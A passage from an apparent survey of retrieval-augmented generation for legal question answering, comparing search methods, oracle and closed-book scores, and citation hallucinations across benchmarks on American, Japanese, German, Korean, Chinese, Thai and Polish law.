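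In one bar question, Pauline, a well-known campaigner in the women's movement, sues a newspaper for invasion of privacy after it prints old rumours that her mother's husband is not her father. The question stipulates that the statements are true. The gold passage lists defences to a claim for "public disclosure of private facts", a phrase that appears in neither the question nor the paraphrase. The structured reasoning goes through the four kinds of privacy claim in American law and identifies this one by name, so the search includes the term used in the passage.

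The same text also suggests that truth could be a defence, but according to the gold passage it is not. GPT-3.5's reasoning was therefore a good search query even though it would have been a bad source. Query expansion can tolerate such mistakes as long as the model then reads only the search results, not the reasoning used to find them.

Paraphrasing did not improve recall on the bar exam and sometimes lowered it. Step-by-step answers improved recall on the bar exam, but on the housing questions they reduced E5-large's recall from 50.6% to 43.8%. Structured reasoning was the most reliable, and it helped BM25 and the smaller embedding models most.

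Newer systems use similar methods. *LawCompass* rewrites the question in legal terms, adds three to five related concepts, and searches with both the original and the rewritten version. Some setups in *CanLegalRAGBench* draft an answer, add it to the query and search again, for three rounds. Without such additions, the benchmark's embedding searches always did better on questions phrased like a lawyer's than on those phrased like a layperson's. Drafting and reranking narrowed the gap in ranking quality.

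Keyword search does well when the query already reads like a court document, so the wording of the query probably also explains why researchers disagree about this method. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, the keyword search method BM25 had a recall at 10 of 19%, compared with 46% for the best setup. But in *When Rules Learn* (2026), BM25 was better than both general and legal embedding models at finding Chinese court cases, and Zheng and colleagues found that it outperformed E5-large on COLIEE and CLERC.

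### Better recall without better answers

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether better searches led to better answers. They used two small models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, so only the differences between conditions matter here. On the bar exam, GPT-4o-mini answered 49.7% of questions correctly with no passage and 50.2% with a passage retrieved with the strongest embedding model and structured reasoning. It answered 62.8% correctly with the gold passage.

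Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If only gold passages help, the expected gain in accuracy is:

gain = increase in recall × (accuracy with the gold passage − accuracy without it)

Giving Llama 3 8B the gold passage raised its bar exam accuracy by about 20 points, from 37.8% to 57.4%. Zheng and colleagues note that a search that finds this passage for 10% more of the questions should therefore add only two points.

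The formula's assumption is too strict, though. When Llama read only the top BM25 result, structured reasoning raised the chance of that result being the gold passage from 1.8% to 3.4%. The formula predicts a gain of 0.3 points, but accuracy rose by 3.7 points, from 39.1% to 42.8%. The expanded search evidently found other useful passages that nobody had marked as gold.

The housing questions gave the opposite result. Structured reasoning made all five search methods more likely to rank a gold statute first, yet Llama's accuracy fell with four of them, by up to 1.2 points. Large differences between search methods also had little effect on accuracy. E5-mistral ranked a gold statute first for 25% of questions and E5-small for 9%, but Llama's accuracy was only 2.7 points higher with E5-mistral.

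E5-small usually picked the wrong statute as the best match, but its results still raised Llama's accuracy on these questions from 58.8% to 67.6%. GPT-4o-mini improved from 48.2% to 71.7% with a retrieved statute, but it also reached 68.5% with GPT-3.5's reasoning and no statute. Most of the benefit on the housing questions therefore didn't depend on finding the right law. Neighbouring sections of a state's eviction law may contain useful hints, or any text on the subject may correct a model's tendency to answer "no" too often. Zheng and colleagues don't test these explanations.

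Essay questions show a similar pattern. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, had seven models write full legal opinions on 81 German practice exam cases. A case description cites about four legal provisions, while its sample solution cites 52, from around twelve laws. A search based on the description has to find provisions for many issues at once, including some that only a trained reader would notice. Across eight retrieval setups, the first 50 results contained between 8.5% and 23.9% of the provisions cited in the solutions. Retrieval raised essay scores by at most 4.1 points out of 100, and three of the seven models did not improve significantly with any setup.

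In other tests, better retrieval did improve answers. In *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026), a system that searched with rewritten queries had a recall of 68%, compared with 54% for ordinary RAG, and gave complete answers to 200 of 546 questions instead of 96. *Legal-R1* (2026) reports that a combined keyword and embedding search doubled the average score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 27.9 to 55.9. A version trained to search in several rounds reached 60.3, with a recall of 81%. In both tests the search found the relevant source far more often than on the bar exam, so the model more often had useful text to draw on. A small model also gains more from a source because it contains less legal knowledge.

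### Legal RAG Bench

*Legal RAG Bench*, from March 2026, ran the same kind of test with much stronger models. It used 4,876 passages from the Criminal Charge Book of Victoria, Australia, a reference work on criminal law and procedure. Experts wrote 100 questions, each meant to need one particular passage, and avoided that passage's wording. The test paired each of three embedding models with each of two language models, and all six pairs answered every question. GPT-5.2 then marked whether each answer agreed with the reference answer and whether the retrieved passages supported it.

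| Embedding model | Gold passage found | Correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct, GPT-5.2 | Grounded, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grounded, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% | 76% | 96% | 87% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% | 73% | 92% | 82% |

*Legal RAG Bench* concludes that the choice of embedding model matters most. Switching embedding models changed correctness by up to 20 points, a statistically significant effect, while switching language models changed it by one or two points, which was not statistically significant.

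Abdur-Rahman and Umar Butler, who wrote the paper, founded Isaacus, which makes the winning Kanon 2 and paid for the benchmark. They disclose this and have published the data and code. Kanon 2 did less well in an independent test, *CanLegalRAGBench*, where its best setup had a recall at 10 of 41%, level with Qwen's embedding model and behind Google's EmbeddingGemma (43%) and Gemini Embedding 2 (46%). The two tests differ in many ways, including the version of Google's main embedding model, but Kanon 2's large lead clearly doesn't carry over to all legal texts.

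The broader conclusion also depends on which models the Butlers chose. Both language models were among the strongest available at the time, so they had little room to differ, whereas the embedding models were 34 points apart at finding the gold passage. Including a weak language model would have made the choice of language model look more important. The Butlers also didn't test the language models closed-book, so the results don't show how many questions the models could have answered without searching.

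To sort the errors, *Legal RAG Bench* applies three checks in a fixed order:

1. If the retrieved passages don't support the answer, it is a hallucination, even if it is correct.
2. If they support it but it is wrong, and the gold passage is missing, it is a retrieval error.
3. If they support it but it is wrong, and the gold passage is there, it is a reasoning error.

A correct and supported answer counts as a success even if the search missed the gold passage. This happened often. With Text Embedding 3 Large, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 77 correct answers although the search had found only 52 of the gold passages, and nearly all its answers were supported by the retrieved passages. Other passages in the book must have been enough to answer many of the questions.

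Gemini 3.1 Pro hallucinated in 17 of 300 answers (5.7%) and GPT-5.2 in 34 (11.3%). GPT-5.2 produced 31 of its hallucinations with the two weaker embedding models. With Kanon 2, it hallucinated three times and Gemini five times. Since the questions were the same each time, this is good evidence that poor search results led GPT-5.2 to add material from elsewhere. The Butlers extend the claim to "production" legal systems, but the evidence for that is weaker because they tested a bare pipeline with default settings.

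These rates aren't comparable with those that Magesh and colleagues found for commercial tools. Some of the 51 answers may be correct. The 51 also exclude wrong answers that follow an irrelevant passage, because the second check classifies those as retrieval errors, whereas Magesh and colleagues' definition would make them hallucinations. GPT-5.2 also marked its own answers, though the Butlers' internal review found its marking 99% accurate.

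### Korean citizens' questions

Search systems have more trouble with questions from the public than with questions written by experts. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, used 1,039 questions that people had sent to the South Korean government, with the officials' replies as reference answers. They removed any question that named a law. They combined three search methods, two rerankers and two language models (GPT-4o and the Korean model EXAONE-3.5) into twelve setups.

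For 52% to 56% of questions, the first 200 search results included none of the laws the officials cited. Retrieval raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers only from 10.4% to between 12.5% and 13.8%. EXAONE's share of incorrect answers fell from 58.6% to between 24% and 28%, but most of that drop was offset by a rise in "inconclusive" results rather than correct ones. A result was inconclusive if the judging model's verdict changed when the order of the two answers was reversed.

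Kim and Lee then looked for the step that mattered most by fitting this equation to each setup:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × Recall@200 + β₂ × NDCG@20

For GPT-4o, placing relevant laws nearer the top after reranking (measured by NDCG@20) was associated with fewer incorrect answers in all six setups. Higher recall in the first search (Recall@200) was not associated with significantly more correct answers in any of the twelve setups, and in two it was associated with significantly fewer. Kim and Lee describe this as a paradox in which finding more relevant law makes answers worse, because the extra material overwhelms the model.

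The study's design doesn't support that explanation. The language model always received 20 passages, however many relevant laws the first search had found. If two questions have the same ranking score, the one with higher recall mostly has extra relevant laws too far down the list to reach the model, so they could hardly have helped or overwhelmed it. The results do support spending effort on the reranker, since a relevant law ranked 150th isn't passed to the model.

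Kim and Lee attributed about 72% of GPT-4o's incorrect answers to misinterpreted law and 27% to wrong retrieval. EXAONE's errors were also mostly misinterpretations, except in two setups where they attributed about 60% to wrong retrieval. This split probably understates the role of retrieval. The judging model, which assigned the causes, was given only the question and the two answers, not the retrieved passages, so it could identify when an answer cited the wrong law but not whether the search had returned the right one. The 27% share also seems too low given that the searches missed every relevant law for more than half of the questions.

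### Where Chinese regulations trip up a search

*Legal-DC* has 2,475 questions on 480 Chinese business laws and regulations. A language model wrote most of the questions from the documents' text, and annotators then selected and corrected them. This makes the search easier than it was for the Korean questions. The benchmark's own system found the right passage for 78% of questions when it split the documents into ordinary chunks, 82% when it split them by article, and 85% when it used both.

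Its remaining failures show that a shared word can mislead the search. For a question about who is responsible for food safety sampling, the search returned an article under which inspectors are "responsible" for their reports, and missed the one that sets out the duties of the national and local regulators. For a question about whether someone who buys a micro-drone must register under their real name, it matched "purchase" and returned a rule about buying chemicals that can be used to make drugs. The right article requires the owner of a drone to register, so linking it to the question depends on recognizing that a buyer becomes an owner.

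Searches also failed by returning passages that met only some of a question's conditions or matched only part of a long legal term.

### What a model does with an irrelevant passage

The model may ignore the passage and answer from its training. In *Legal-DC*'s food safety and drone examples, the search missed the right article but the model still gave the right answer, so the user gets correct information without a source that supports it. GPT-5.2 seems to have done this more often than Gemini in *Legal RAG Bench*. With the two weaker embedding models, GPT-5.2's answers were 9 or 10 points less likely to be supported by the passages, but almost as likely to be correct.

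The model may instead follow the irrelevant passage, even when the right source is also in the prompt. *Legal-DC* gives an example where the question was who draws up model contracts. The search returned a general article, which gives the task to market regulators at provincial level or above, and an article on used-car sales, which names a different department. The model gave the answer for used cars, which was faithful to a real provision but wrong for the question. A better search would have helped only by leaving out the used-car article or ranking it lower.

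*CanLegalRAGBench* suggests that models often follow the wrong source. When Gemini 2.5 Flash worked from cases chosen by experts, 58% of the claims in its answers agreed with the experts' answers, compared with 43% when it worked from cases found by its own search. The share of claims supported by the documents barely changed, from 78% to 77%, but the search often supplied different cases from those the experts had chosen. The drop in agreement partly overstates the search's errors, because experts who reviewed the results for 30 questions found that some relevant cases were missing from the expert-chosen set.

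The safest response to an irrelevant passage is often to decline to answer, but these tests provide little evidence of how often models do so. Zheng and colleagues' questions require a choice between fixed options. Kim and Lee instructed their models to explain what was missing if the passages were insufficient, but did not count how often the models did so. *Legal RAG Bench* counts an answer as correct only if it contains the reference answer, so a refusal earns no credit. A developer tuning a system to score well on it would have a reason to make the model guess.

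## How much retrieved statutes improve answers

Even when a search finds the right law, retrieval only helps if the model can use it to answer correctly. This should be easiest with statutes, because a statute states its rule outright in a numbered provision, while a reader has to work out a precedent's rule from the judgment.

### The share of the gap closed

The oracle condition shows how much a perfect search could add to a model's closed-book score. A real search achieves this share of the possible gain:

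share of the gap closed = (retrieval score − closed-book score) / (oracle score − closed-book score)

The share is 0 if the retrieved passages add nothing and 1 if they help as much as the gold passages. Cengiz (2026), in *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law*, applied the same formula to 300 questions from Polish entrance exams for trainee lawyers. The model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had to choose one of three answers and name the statutory article behind it. It named the official article for 47.0% of questions closed-book, 67.3% with the search system that ranked articles best, and 70.3% with the official article in the prompt. Search therefore gained 20.3 of a possible 23.3 points, a share of 87%.

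The formula doesn't count the errors that remain even with the gold passages, so a search can close the whole gap while most answers are still wrong. It is also unreliable when the gap is very small. The same model chose the right answer to 92.7% of the questions closed-book, 96.3% with the search system and 94.3% with the official article. The formula gives about 220% here, but differences this small could be due to chance.

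Supplying statutes can also make answers worse. When Cengiz supplied random articles from the correct law, the model named the right article for only 37.7% of questions, fewer than with no sources. Random articles from the whole collection lowered the figure further, to 25.3%. The model seems to cite whatever is in its prompt. Cengiz concludes that plausible but wrong provisions displace what the model learned in training, but plausibility can't be the main cause, because the less plausible articles lowered accuracy more.

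### A small model on the Japanese bar exam

Shin's system for Japanese law, XLaw-JP-27B (October 2026), shows how much statutes can help a small model. It uses Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The multiple-choice paper of the Japanese bar exam has 77 questions on constitutional, civil and criminal law, worth 175 points. Closed-book, the model scored 79 on the 2024 paper and 88 on the 2026 paper, below the pass marks of 93 and 99.

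Shin built two retrievers for the same collection of statutes and case summaries. The first searches only the laws for the question's subject, merges keyword and embedding results, and reranks them. With it, the model scored 104 and 105, gains of 25 and 17 points. The second also looks up any article that the question cites by number, and it searches separately for each of the question's five statements because they usually concern different articles. It found 50% of the articles on Shin's reference list, while the first found 40%, and the model's average scores with it were 112 and 108. The list contains articles cited in fully correct answers, so it is only a rough guide to what the questions require.

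There is little doubt that retrieval helps, since the second retriever added between 16 and 42 points in single runs on six exam papers from 2019 to 2026. The size of the gain on any one paper is less certain. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run and each exam paper is short, the same system's scores on one paper differed by 10 to 16 points across four runs. The gains of 17 and 25 points come from single runs. Using the first retriever's average score over four runs, they are closer to 16 and 18.

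The system's scores varied widely by subject. On the 2024 and 2026 papers combined, the finished system earned 87% of the points in civil law, 80% in criminal law and 49% in constitutional law. On the 2025 paper, two of its four runs scored below the minimum for constitutional law, although their totals were well above the pass mark. Shin argues that constitutional questions depend on how courts have reasoned about rights, and that a collection made up mostly of statutes contains little of that reasoning.

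Other evidence supports this. *JBE-QA* (2025) tested 26 models without retrieval on 3,464 true-or-false statements from the same exam and found constitutional law generally easier than the Civil Code or the Penal Code. Constitutional law probably becomes the weakest subject with retrieval because statutes settle many civil and criminal questions but few constitutional ones. *日本の司法試験を題材とした GPTモデルの評価* (Choi, Kasai and Sakaguchi; チェ, 笠井 and 坂口) found that the much older GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 got only 30% to 40% of the exam right. These models knew many statutes, but they too did badly on questions that required knowledge of precedents.

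### Training the model on its own past answers

Shin also used past exams for training. In one run, the untuned model used retrieved statutes to answer the 383 questions from the 2019 to 2023 exams, and 238 of its answers exactly matched the official key. Shin picked 150 of these correct answers at random and trained the model on them word for word, including the reasoning and the retrieved passages, together with 91 contract reviews.

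The training raised the average score per run by 3 points on the 2024 paper and 8 on the 2026 paper. The finished system also answers each question four times and takes the most common answer. With this voting, it scored 129 on the 2024 paper and 130 on the 2026 paper, compared with 123 and 118 for the untuned model. Successful human candidates averaged 126 in 2026.

The evidence for the training effect is weaker than the evidence for retrieval. The 95% confidence intervals for both voted gains include zero. Shin found a statistically significant improvement on the *JBE-QA* statements, but some of these came from the exam papers that supplied the training answers. The official key can be used to check only the final answer, not the reasoning. In one of Shin's examples, the trained model answers a civil law question correctly but supports one point with a Supreme Court docket number that was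 not in the retrieved passages and that Shin could not verify. Training on answers selected this way could reinforce such citations, but Shin does not test this.

Several other changes failed, and some of the failures suggest that reasoning matters as much as access to the law:

- Shin trained the model on 15,000 short synthetic answers based on retrieved statutes. Its exam answers shrank from about 2,300 tokens to around 300, and its score on the 2026 paper fell from 105 to 70. That is below its closed-book score, even though it had the same search program.
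- Shin showed the model the full text of every article it had cited and asked it to check its answer. Of 1,232 answers, 38 changed from wrong to right and 44 from right to wrong.
- Judging each statement separately, with its own search, scored 116 and 120, below the 130 and 129 of the voted system. The model apparently uses the relationships between statements to rule out combinations.
- A mode with much longer reasoning improved results on single true-or-false statements but scored only 58 on the 2026 paper, because 27% of the answers ran out of space.
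- Training on about six times as many of the model's own answers scored 123 on both papers, slightly below the original 150.

### Errors that remain with the right article

The exam papers have no gold passages, so Shin ran the oracle condition on two other tests. One consists of 511 true-or-false statements about the Japanese Civil Code from COLIEE, a competition in legal search and reasoning. Shin scores it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. The untuned model scored 0.314 closed-book, 0.598 with the second retriever and 0.641 with the gold articles:

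(0.598 − 0.314) / (0.641 − 0.314) = 0.284 / 0.327 ≈ 87%

The search therefore produced most of the improvement that perfect retrieval would. But even with the right article in the prompt, the model misjudged 19% of the statements, compared with 35% without retrieved text, so perfect retrieval would remove fewer than half of its errors.

The other test, LawQA-JP, has 140 four-choice questions, most of them about financial and pharmaceutical regulation. Here the untuned model's accuracy was 0.580 closed-book, 0.770 with the first retriever and 0.936 with the gold articles:

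(0.770 − 0.580) / (0.936 − 0.580) = 0.190 / 0.356 ≈ 53%

This time the search was the main obstacle. The model missed 23% of the questions with retrieval but only 6% with the gold articles.

Shin concludes from the Civil Code figures that legal reasoning is what limits scores on the bar exam. That may be true of the civil law questions, but it is less convincing for constitutional law, where the collection probably lacks much of the material the questions require.

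In *LawQA-JP*, Uematsu and Osugi (植松 and 大杉, 2026) describe how Japan's Digital Agency created the test, and they report results for four other models. Each question depends on at most three articles of law, and on 1.36 on average. With those articles in the prompt, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 96.4% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 65.7% to 95.0%. GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three OpenAI models tested, improved only from 46.4% to 55.7%, a gain that was not statistically significant. A weak model may therefore gain little from articles that let a stronger one answer almost every question correctly.

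Two of the questions show the difference between lacking the relevant law and misapplying it. One asks which pairing of a company document with its public inspection period is wrong under Article 25 of the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act. All four models got this wrong without the article and right with it, since they then only had to compare each option with the text. The other asks when a securities firm doesn't need a policy on getting clients the best terms for their trades. The answer depends on an exception for derivatives in the regulations under the Act, and only two of the four models answered correctly even with the text. Uematsu and Osugi suggest that the models relied on a sensible association instead of applying the formal exception. A model could miss the exception for options in the farmer's case in the same way.

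Some errors in an oracle condition may come from the answer key. In *複数の LLMを用いた法令 QAタスクの Ground Truth Curation*, Uematsu and Osugi had three models answer 140 expert-written questions about statutes. Experts then reviewed the questions on which the answers didn't match and found that some of the official answers were wrong.

### Simple questions and tax cases in Thailand

*NitiBench* (Akarajaradwong, Pothavorn and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on easy and hard questions about written law. The easy questions cover 21 Thai financial laws. Annotators wrote each one from a particular section, so that section is usually enough to answer it. The hard questions are real tax cases that require several sections and more reasoning. The study measured how fully each answer covered the points in the reference answer.

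On the easy questions, coverage was 60.3 out of 100 closed-book, 89.7 with retrieval and 93.4 with the gold sections. On the tax cases it was 46, 51 and 52. Retrieval achieved 89% of the gain that the gold sections gave on the easy questions and 83% on the tax cases. Even with the gold sections, though, coverage on the tax cases was 48 points short of full, compared with 7 points on the easy questions.

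Akarajaradwong and colleagues treat an answer that contradicts the reference answer as a sign of hallucination. On the easy questions, which could each be answered from one section, retrieval cut the rate of contradictions from 19.9% closed-book to 4.0%. On the tax cases, the rate hardly changed, at 48% closed-book, 44% with retrieval and 46% with the gold sections.

Retrieval also had a drawback in the tax cases. The model cited 46% of the relevant sections closed-book, but 39% when it had search results. Its closed-book citations included 26 correct ones to sections the search had missed. When it had search results, only 5 of its 101 citations were to sections outside them. Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest that retrieval makes a model less likely to use its own knowledge, which could be better than what the search returns.

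### Statutes in German exam essays

Full essays are a much harder test of the second premise. In GPBam (November 2026), the German exam test by Zubaer and colleagues, the best search setup found nearly three times as many of the relevant provisions as the worst. But no setup raised any of the seven models' average scores by more than 4.1 points out of 100.

The oracle condition shows that poor search was only part of the problem. It gave the models the full text of 91% of the provisions cited in the sample solutions, yet scores rose by only 2 to 6 points across the seven models. Six of the gains were statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the seven, rose from 43.8 to 47.9, and its best retrieval setup also scored 47.9. By the formula, retrieval closed 100% of the gap, although the answers still earned less than half the marks. The 100% figure overstates the usual benefit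 of retrieval because it uses the best of eight setups, and the other seven scored between 42.8 and 45.1.

Even with the gold provisions in the prompt, no model cited more than 41% of the provisions in the sample solutions. An essay writer has to work out which issue each provision bears on, and the text of a statute doesn't state this.

Only the prompt with retrieval included a warning that the selection of statutes was incomplete and partly irrelevant. To check whether this difference in instructions mattered, Zubaer and colleagues gave three of the models the names of the gold provisions without their text. Scores changed by −0.2 to +0.6 points, so the oracle's gains came from the text of the statutes.

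Three language models marked the essays, and no lawyer has checked the marks. When Claude Opus 5 marked 21 of the essays, it ranked them in a similar order to the three models but appeared to penalise invented provisions more. If retrieval mainly prevents invented provisions, the published scores may understate its benefit.

### Why knowing the statutes goes with better essays

Without retrieval, the 32 models in GPBam scored between 4.8 and 76.4. Zubaer and colleagues also asked each model to recite 100 of the provisions most cited in the sample solutions. Models that recited more accurately tended to write better essays (Spearman's ρ = 0.92, where 1 means the two rankings are identical).

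This correlation doesn't show that knowing the wording produces better essays. Larger or better-trained models tend to memorize more text and also to reason better. A general index of model ability correlated with the essay scores almost as strongly, at 0.85. After controlling for that index, the correlation between recitation and essay scores was still 0.75, so general ability doesn't explain all of it. But a model trained on a lot of German law has probably been trained on commentaries, judgments and solved cases as well as statutes, and accurate recitation may be a sign of that broader training.

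The oracle condition is better evidence about cause because it changes only the statutes and instructions in the prompt. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 4.1 points, a small part of the 33 points separating it from Claude Opus 5. This suggests that missing statutory text was not the main reason DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored lower.

Broader legal knowledge may still matter a great deal. A model that learned administrative law in training can identify issues in the facts that a model with only the statute may miss. German courts have also developed doctrines that the statutes rarely name. Zubaer and colleagues found that 0.4% of statute passages and 38.5% of court decisions contained doctrinal terms of the kind the cases raise, and the oracle supplied none of those decisions.

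### Whether retrieval or reasoning limits accuracy

*Legal RAG Bench* concludes that accuracy depends mainly on retrieval, while Shin and Zubaer and colleagues put more weight on the model's ability to apply the law. The table shows how both conclusions can be right. All scores are out of 100, and the last column shows how many points the model still loses when given the gold provisions. The German rows use each model's best retrieval setup.

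| Test and model | Closed-book | Retrieval | Oracle | Gap closed | Missing with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai financial law, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3 | 89.7 | 93.4 | 89% | 6.6 |
| LawQA-JP, Qwen3.8-27B | 58.0 | 77.0 | 93.6 | 53% | 6.4 |
| Japanese Civil Code, Qwen3.8-27B | 64.8 | 79.5 | 80.6 | 93% | 19.4 |
| Thai tax cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 83% | 48.0 |
| German essays, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.8 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 100% | 52.1 |
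| German essays, gpt-oss-120b | 29.8 | 32.4 | 35.6 | 44% | 64.4 |

The Civil Code row uses accuracy, which is why it gives 93% and not the 87% from the correlation coefficient.

On the first two tests, one or a few provisions usually settle the question, so most of the difficulty is in finding them. The same is true of the single-passage questions in *Legal RAG Bench*. A German sample solution cites dozens of provisions, so finding one more can affect only a small part of the essay. Adding Bavarian state law to the German collection raised the share of cited provisions it contained from 54% to 91%, but essay scores changed by between −0.8 and +1.8 points in the five models tested with both collections.

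The format of the answer also matters. A true-or-false statement already identifies the issue, so the model only has to compare it with the law. Multiple-choice options let a model eliminate wrong answers, which is how Cengiz explains the high closed-book scores on the Polish exam. Scores for written answers can be misleading. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that legal context generally made models' answers more similar in wording to experts' answers, but similar wording didn't always mean an answer was factually correct.

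Retrieval also adds less when the model already knows the law. The Polish exam left almost no room for improvement, although Cengiz notes that models with closed-book scores in the 60s and 70s on another Polish legal test gained substantially from retrieval. *ARGUS* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 American bar questions, for which the sources are mostly court decisions. The model answered 76% correctly with no passage and 73% with BM25 results. With so few questions, the three-point drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the search helped. With the gold passage, the model scored 75% in one setup and 82% in another that also changed the prompt.

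Search and reasoning can also both seriously limit accuracy on the same test. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash was less accurate when it relied on its own search. But even with cases chosen by experts, the three models tested were only 58% to 63% accurate.

### The strongest models

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 171 out of 175 on the 2026 Japanese bar paper and 173 out of 175 on the 2024 paper, so retrieval or better reasoning could add at most four points to either score. Shin doesn't say whether the model had access to retrieved statutes for these papers. The 2024 paper and its answers have been public for years, so they may have been in the model's training data.

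In an explicitly closed-book test on LawQA-JP, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 88.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.1% for the much smaller XLaw-JP-27B with retrieval. However, XLaw-JP-27B reached 94.3% when given the gold articles, and GPT-4.1 scored 96.4%. Retrieved statutes would therefore probably help even Claude Opus 5.5 with specialised regulation.

The strongest models had a larger advantage on the German essays. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 without any sources, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 47.9 with nearly all the relevant statutes. Part of Claude's lead may come from its setup, because it was the only model to run inside an agent program with its own instructions.

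High exam marks also don't carry over to longer legal assignments. In LegalReasonBench, a test by the AI data company micro1, the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 50.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46.5%. No model met every criterion on any assignment. All were better at spotting legal issues than at identifying the governing law or applying it to the facts.

It is unclear how often the strongest models misapply a statute in their prompt. Zubaer and colleagues tested their two best models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, only without retrieval, and Shin gives no oracle score for Claude Opus 5.5.

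## What past exam questions and answers add, and how they mislead

A statute gives a model the rule but no example of how to apply it, and models in the German essay test lost most of their marks in applying the law. Past exam questions with answers contain such examples, so builders of a RAG system can add them to the collection, hoping that the model will learn from them as students do.

### What a solved question contains

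How much can be learned from a past question depends on its answer. A model essay answer shows the whole method, in the order and style examiners expect. American law students learn this method as IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion). The answer key to a multiple-choice exam may give only the number of the correct option for each question.

An answer that is only a number can still convey a legal rule if the question consists of statements about the law. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (Shin, 2026) reprints a question that asks which of five statements about inheritance are wrong. According to one, if a parent and child both die and nobody knows who died first, the grandchild inherits in the child's place. According to another, the grandchild also does so if the child renounces the inheritance. Japan's Civil Code lets a grandchild step in for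 a child who has died but not for one who has renounced, so the first statement is right and the second is wrong.

The two statements share most of their words, so a search for one would probably find the other. A model that copied the answer from one to the other would be wrong, just as it would be if it copied the exam answer about an ordinary offer into the farmer's case.

A past exam answer isn't legal authority, so a lawyer who finds a rule in one still needs the statute or decision behind it. The answer may also simplify the law, contain a mistake or predate a reform.

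### Past answers in a Japanese essay test

Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada tested how past answers affect models' essays in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (April 2026). Three models each answered 21 questions from the compulsory subjects of the 2021, 2022 and 2023 exams under three conditions. The first condition provided only the question. The second added questions and sample answers from the 2018 and 2019 exams. The third included those examples and the relevant statutes, which one of the researchers had selected using published solutions.

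Seven law faculty experts, one for each subject, marked the 189 essays out of 100. A law graduate then checked every mention of a law or precedent and counted it as false if the source didn't exist or the essay misquoted it.

| Model and prompt | Average score | Mentions of laws and precedents | False mentions | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, question only | 22.3 | 144 | 21 | 14.6% |
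| Claude 3 Opus, past answers | 30.4 | 301 | 53 | 17.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus, past answers and statutes | 37.1 | 356 | 18 | 5.1% |
| o3, question only | 29.8 | 681 | 236 | 34.7% |
| o3, past answers | 29.4 | 574 | 177 | 30.8% |
| o3, past answers and statutes | 30.5 | 552 | 126 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, question only | 16.2 | 103 | 12 | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, past answers | 16.8 | 139 | 16 | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o, past answers and statutes | 17.6 | 166 | 17 | 10.2% |

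The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. In the real exam, a candidate who scores below 25% fails outright, and the average over all the essays was 25.6.

Past answers clearly helped only Claude 3 Opus, and more than half of its gain came from constitutional law, where its average rose from 20.7 to 50.7. Its average gain in the other six subjects was about 4.5 points. The jump in constitutional law is hard to interpret because it rests on three essays per condition and one marker. But o3 scored 51.3 there without examples, so Claude may already have known enough constitutional law and needed to see how to present it.

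With past answers, Claude also cited twice as many sources, and its false citations rose from an average of one per essay to two and a half. The model probably learned from the sample answers that a good essay cites its sources, but they didn't supply the sources for the new question. When the statutes were added as well, Claude cited even more sources and made fewer false citations than it had with neither.

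Statutes in the prompt can't prevent a model from inventing precedents, which was the larger problem. Across all the essays, 66.9% of the mentions of precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of the mentions of laws. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada don't break these rates down by prompt, so some of the improvement with statutes may come from models citing more laws and fewer cases when given statutes.

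o3's results show that exam marks can fail to reflect hallucinations. Its false citations fell by almost half between the first condition and the third, but its average score rose by less than a point. The law graduate found 539 false mentions in its 63 essays, while only seven of the experts' comments on o3's work mentioned invented sources. Comments were optional, so the experts may have noticed more invented sources than they mentioned, but these hardly affected their marks.

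The comments suggest that the past answers improved the essays' format but did little for their application of the law to the facts. Complaints about format, such as essays written in bullet points, appeared in 10 of the 36 comments on essays without examples and in 2 of the 32 on essays with them. Complaints about weak application appeared at nearly the same rate, in 13 of the 36 and 10 of the 32. Once the models also had the statutes, complaints about missing or incorrect statutes fell from 11 of 32 comments to 6 of 36.

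Good form gets few marks by itself. To check their marking, Zubaer and colleagues answered each of their 81 German cases with the reference solution to a different case. Every answer scored 0 out of 100, even though the solutions were expert-written, correctly structured and full of statutory references. A model that copied a whole past essay would fail completely, but a marker would find a subtler mixture of old and new material harder to catch.

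The Japanese experiment used fixed examples, so it doesn't test retrieval itself. The models saw good answers from earlier years, but not the past questions most like the new one. The experiment also had no condition with statutes alone, which leaves open whether Claude needed the past answers to make good use of the statutes.

### Searching for a similar solved question

*CBR-RAG* (Wiratunga, Abeyratne and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method for choosing the examples by similarity. CBR stands for case-based reasoning, an older AI approach in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar one and reusing its solution. Researchers have long applied it to law, for example in HYPO, a system that compared trade secret disputes.

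The "cases" in CBR-RAG are solved questions, not court cases. The collection has 2,084 of them, which GPT-4 wrote from Australian legal documents. The system stores each one as a tuple:

c = ⟨Q, S, E, A⟩

Q is the question, A is the answer, S is the supporting passage from the original document, and E is a list of the names and identifiers in that passage, such as the parties and acts.

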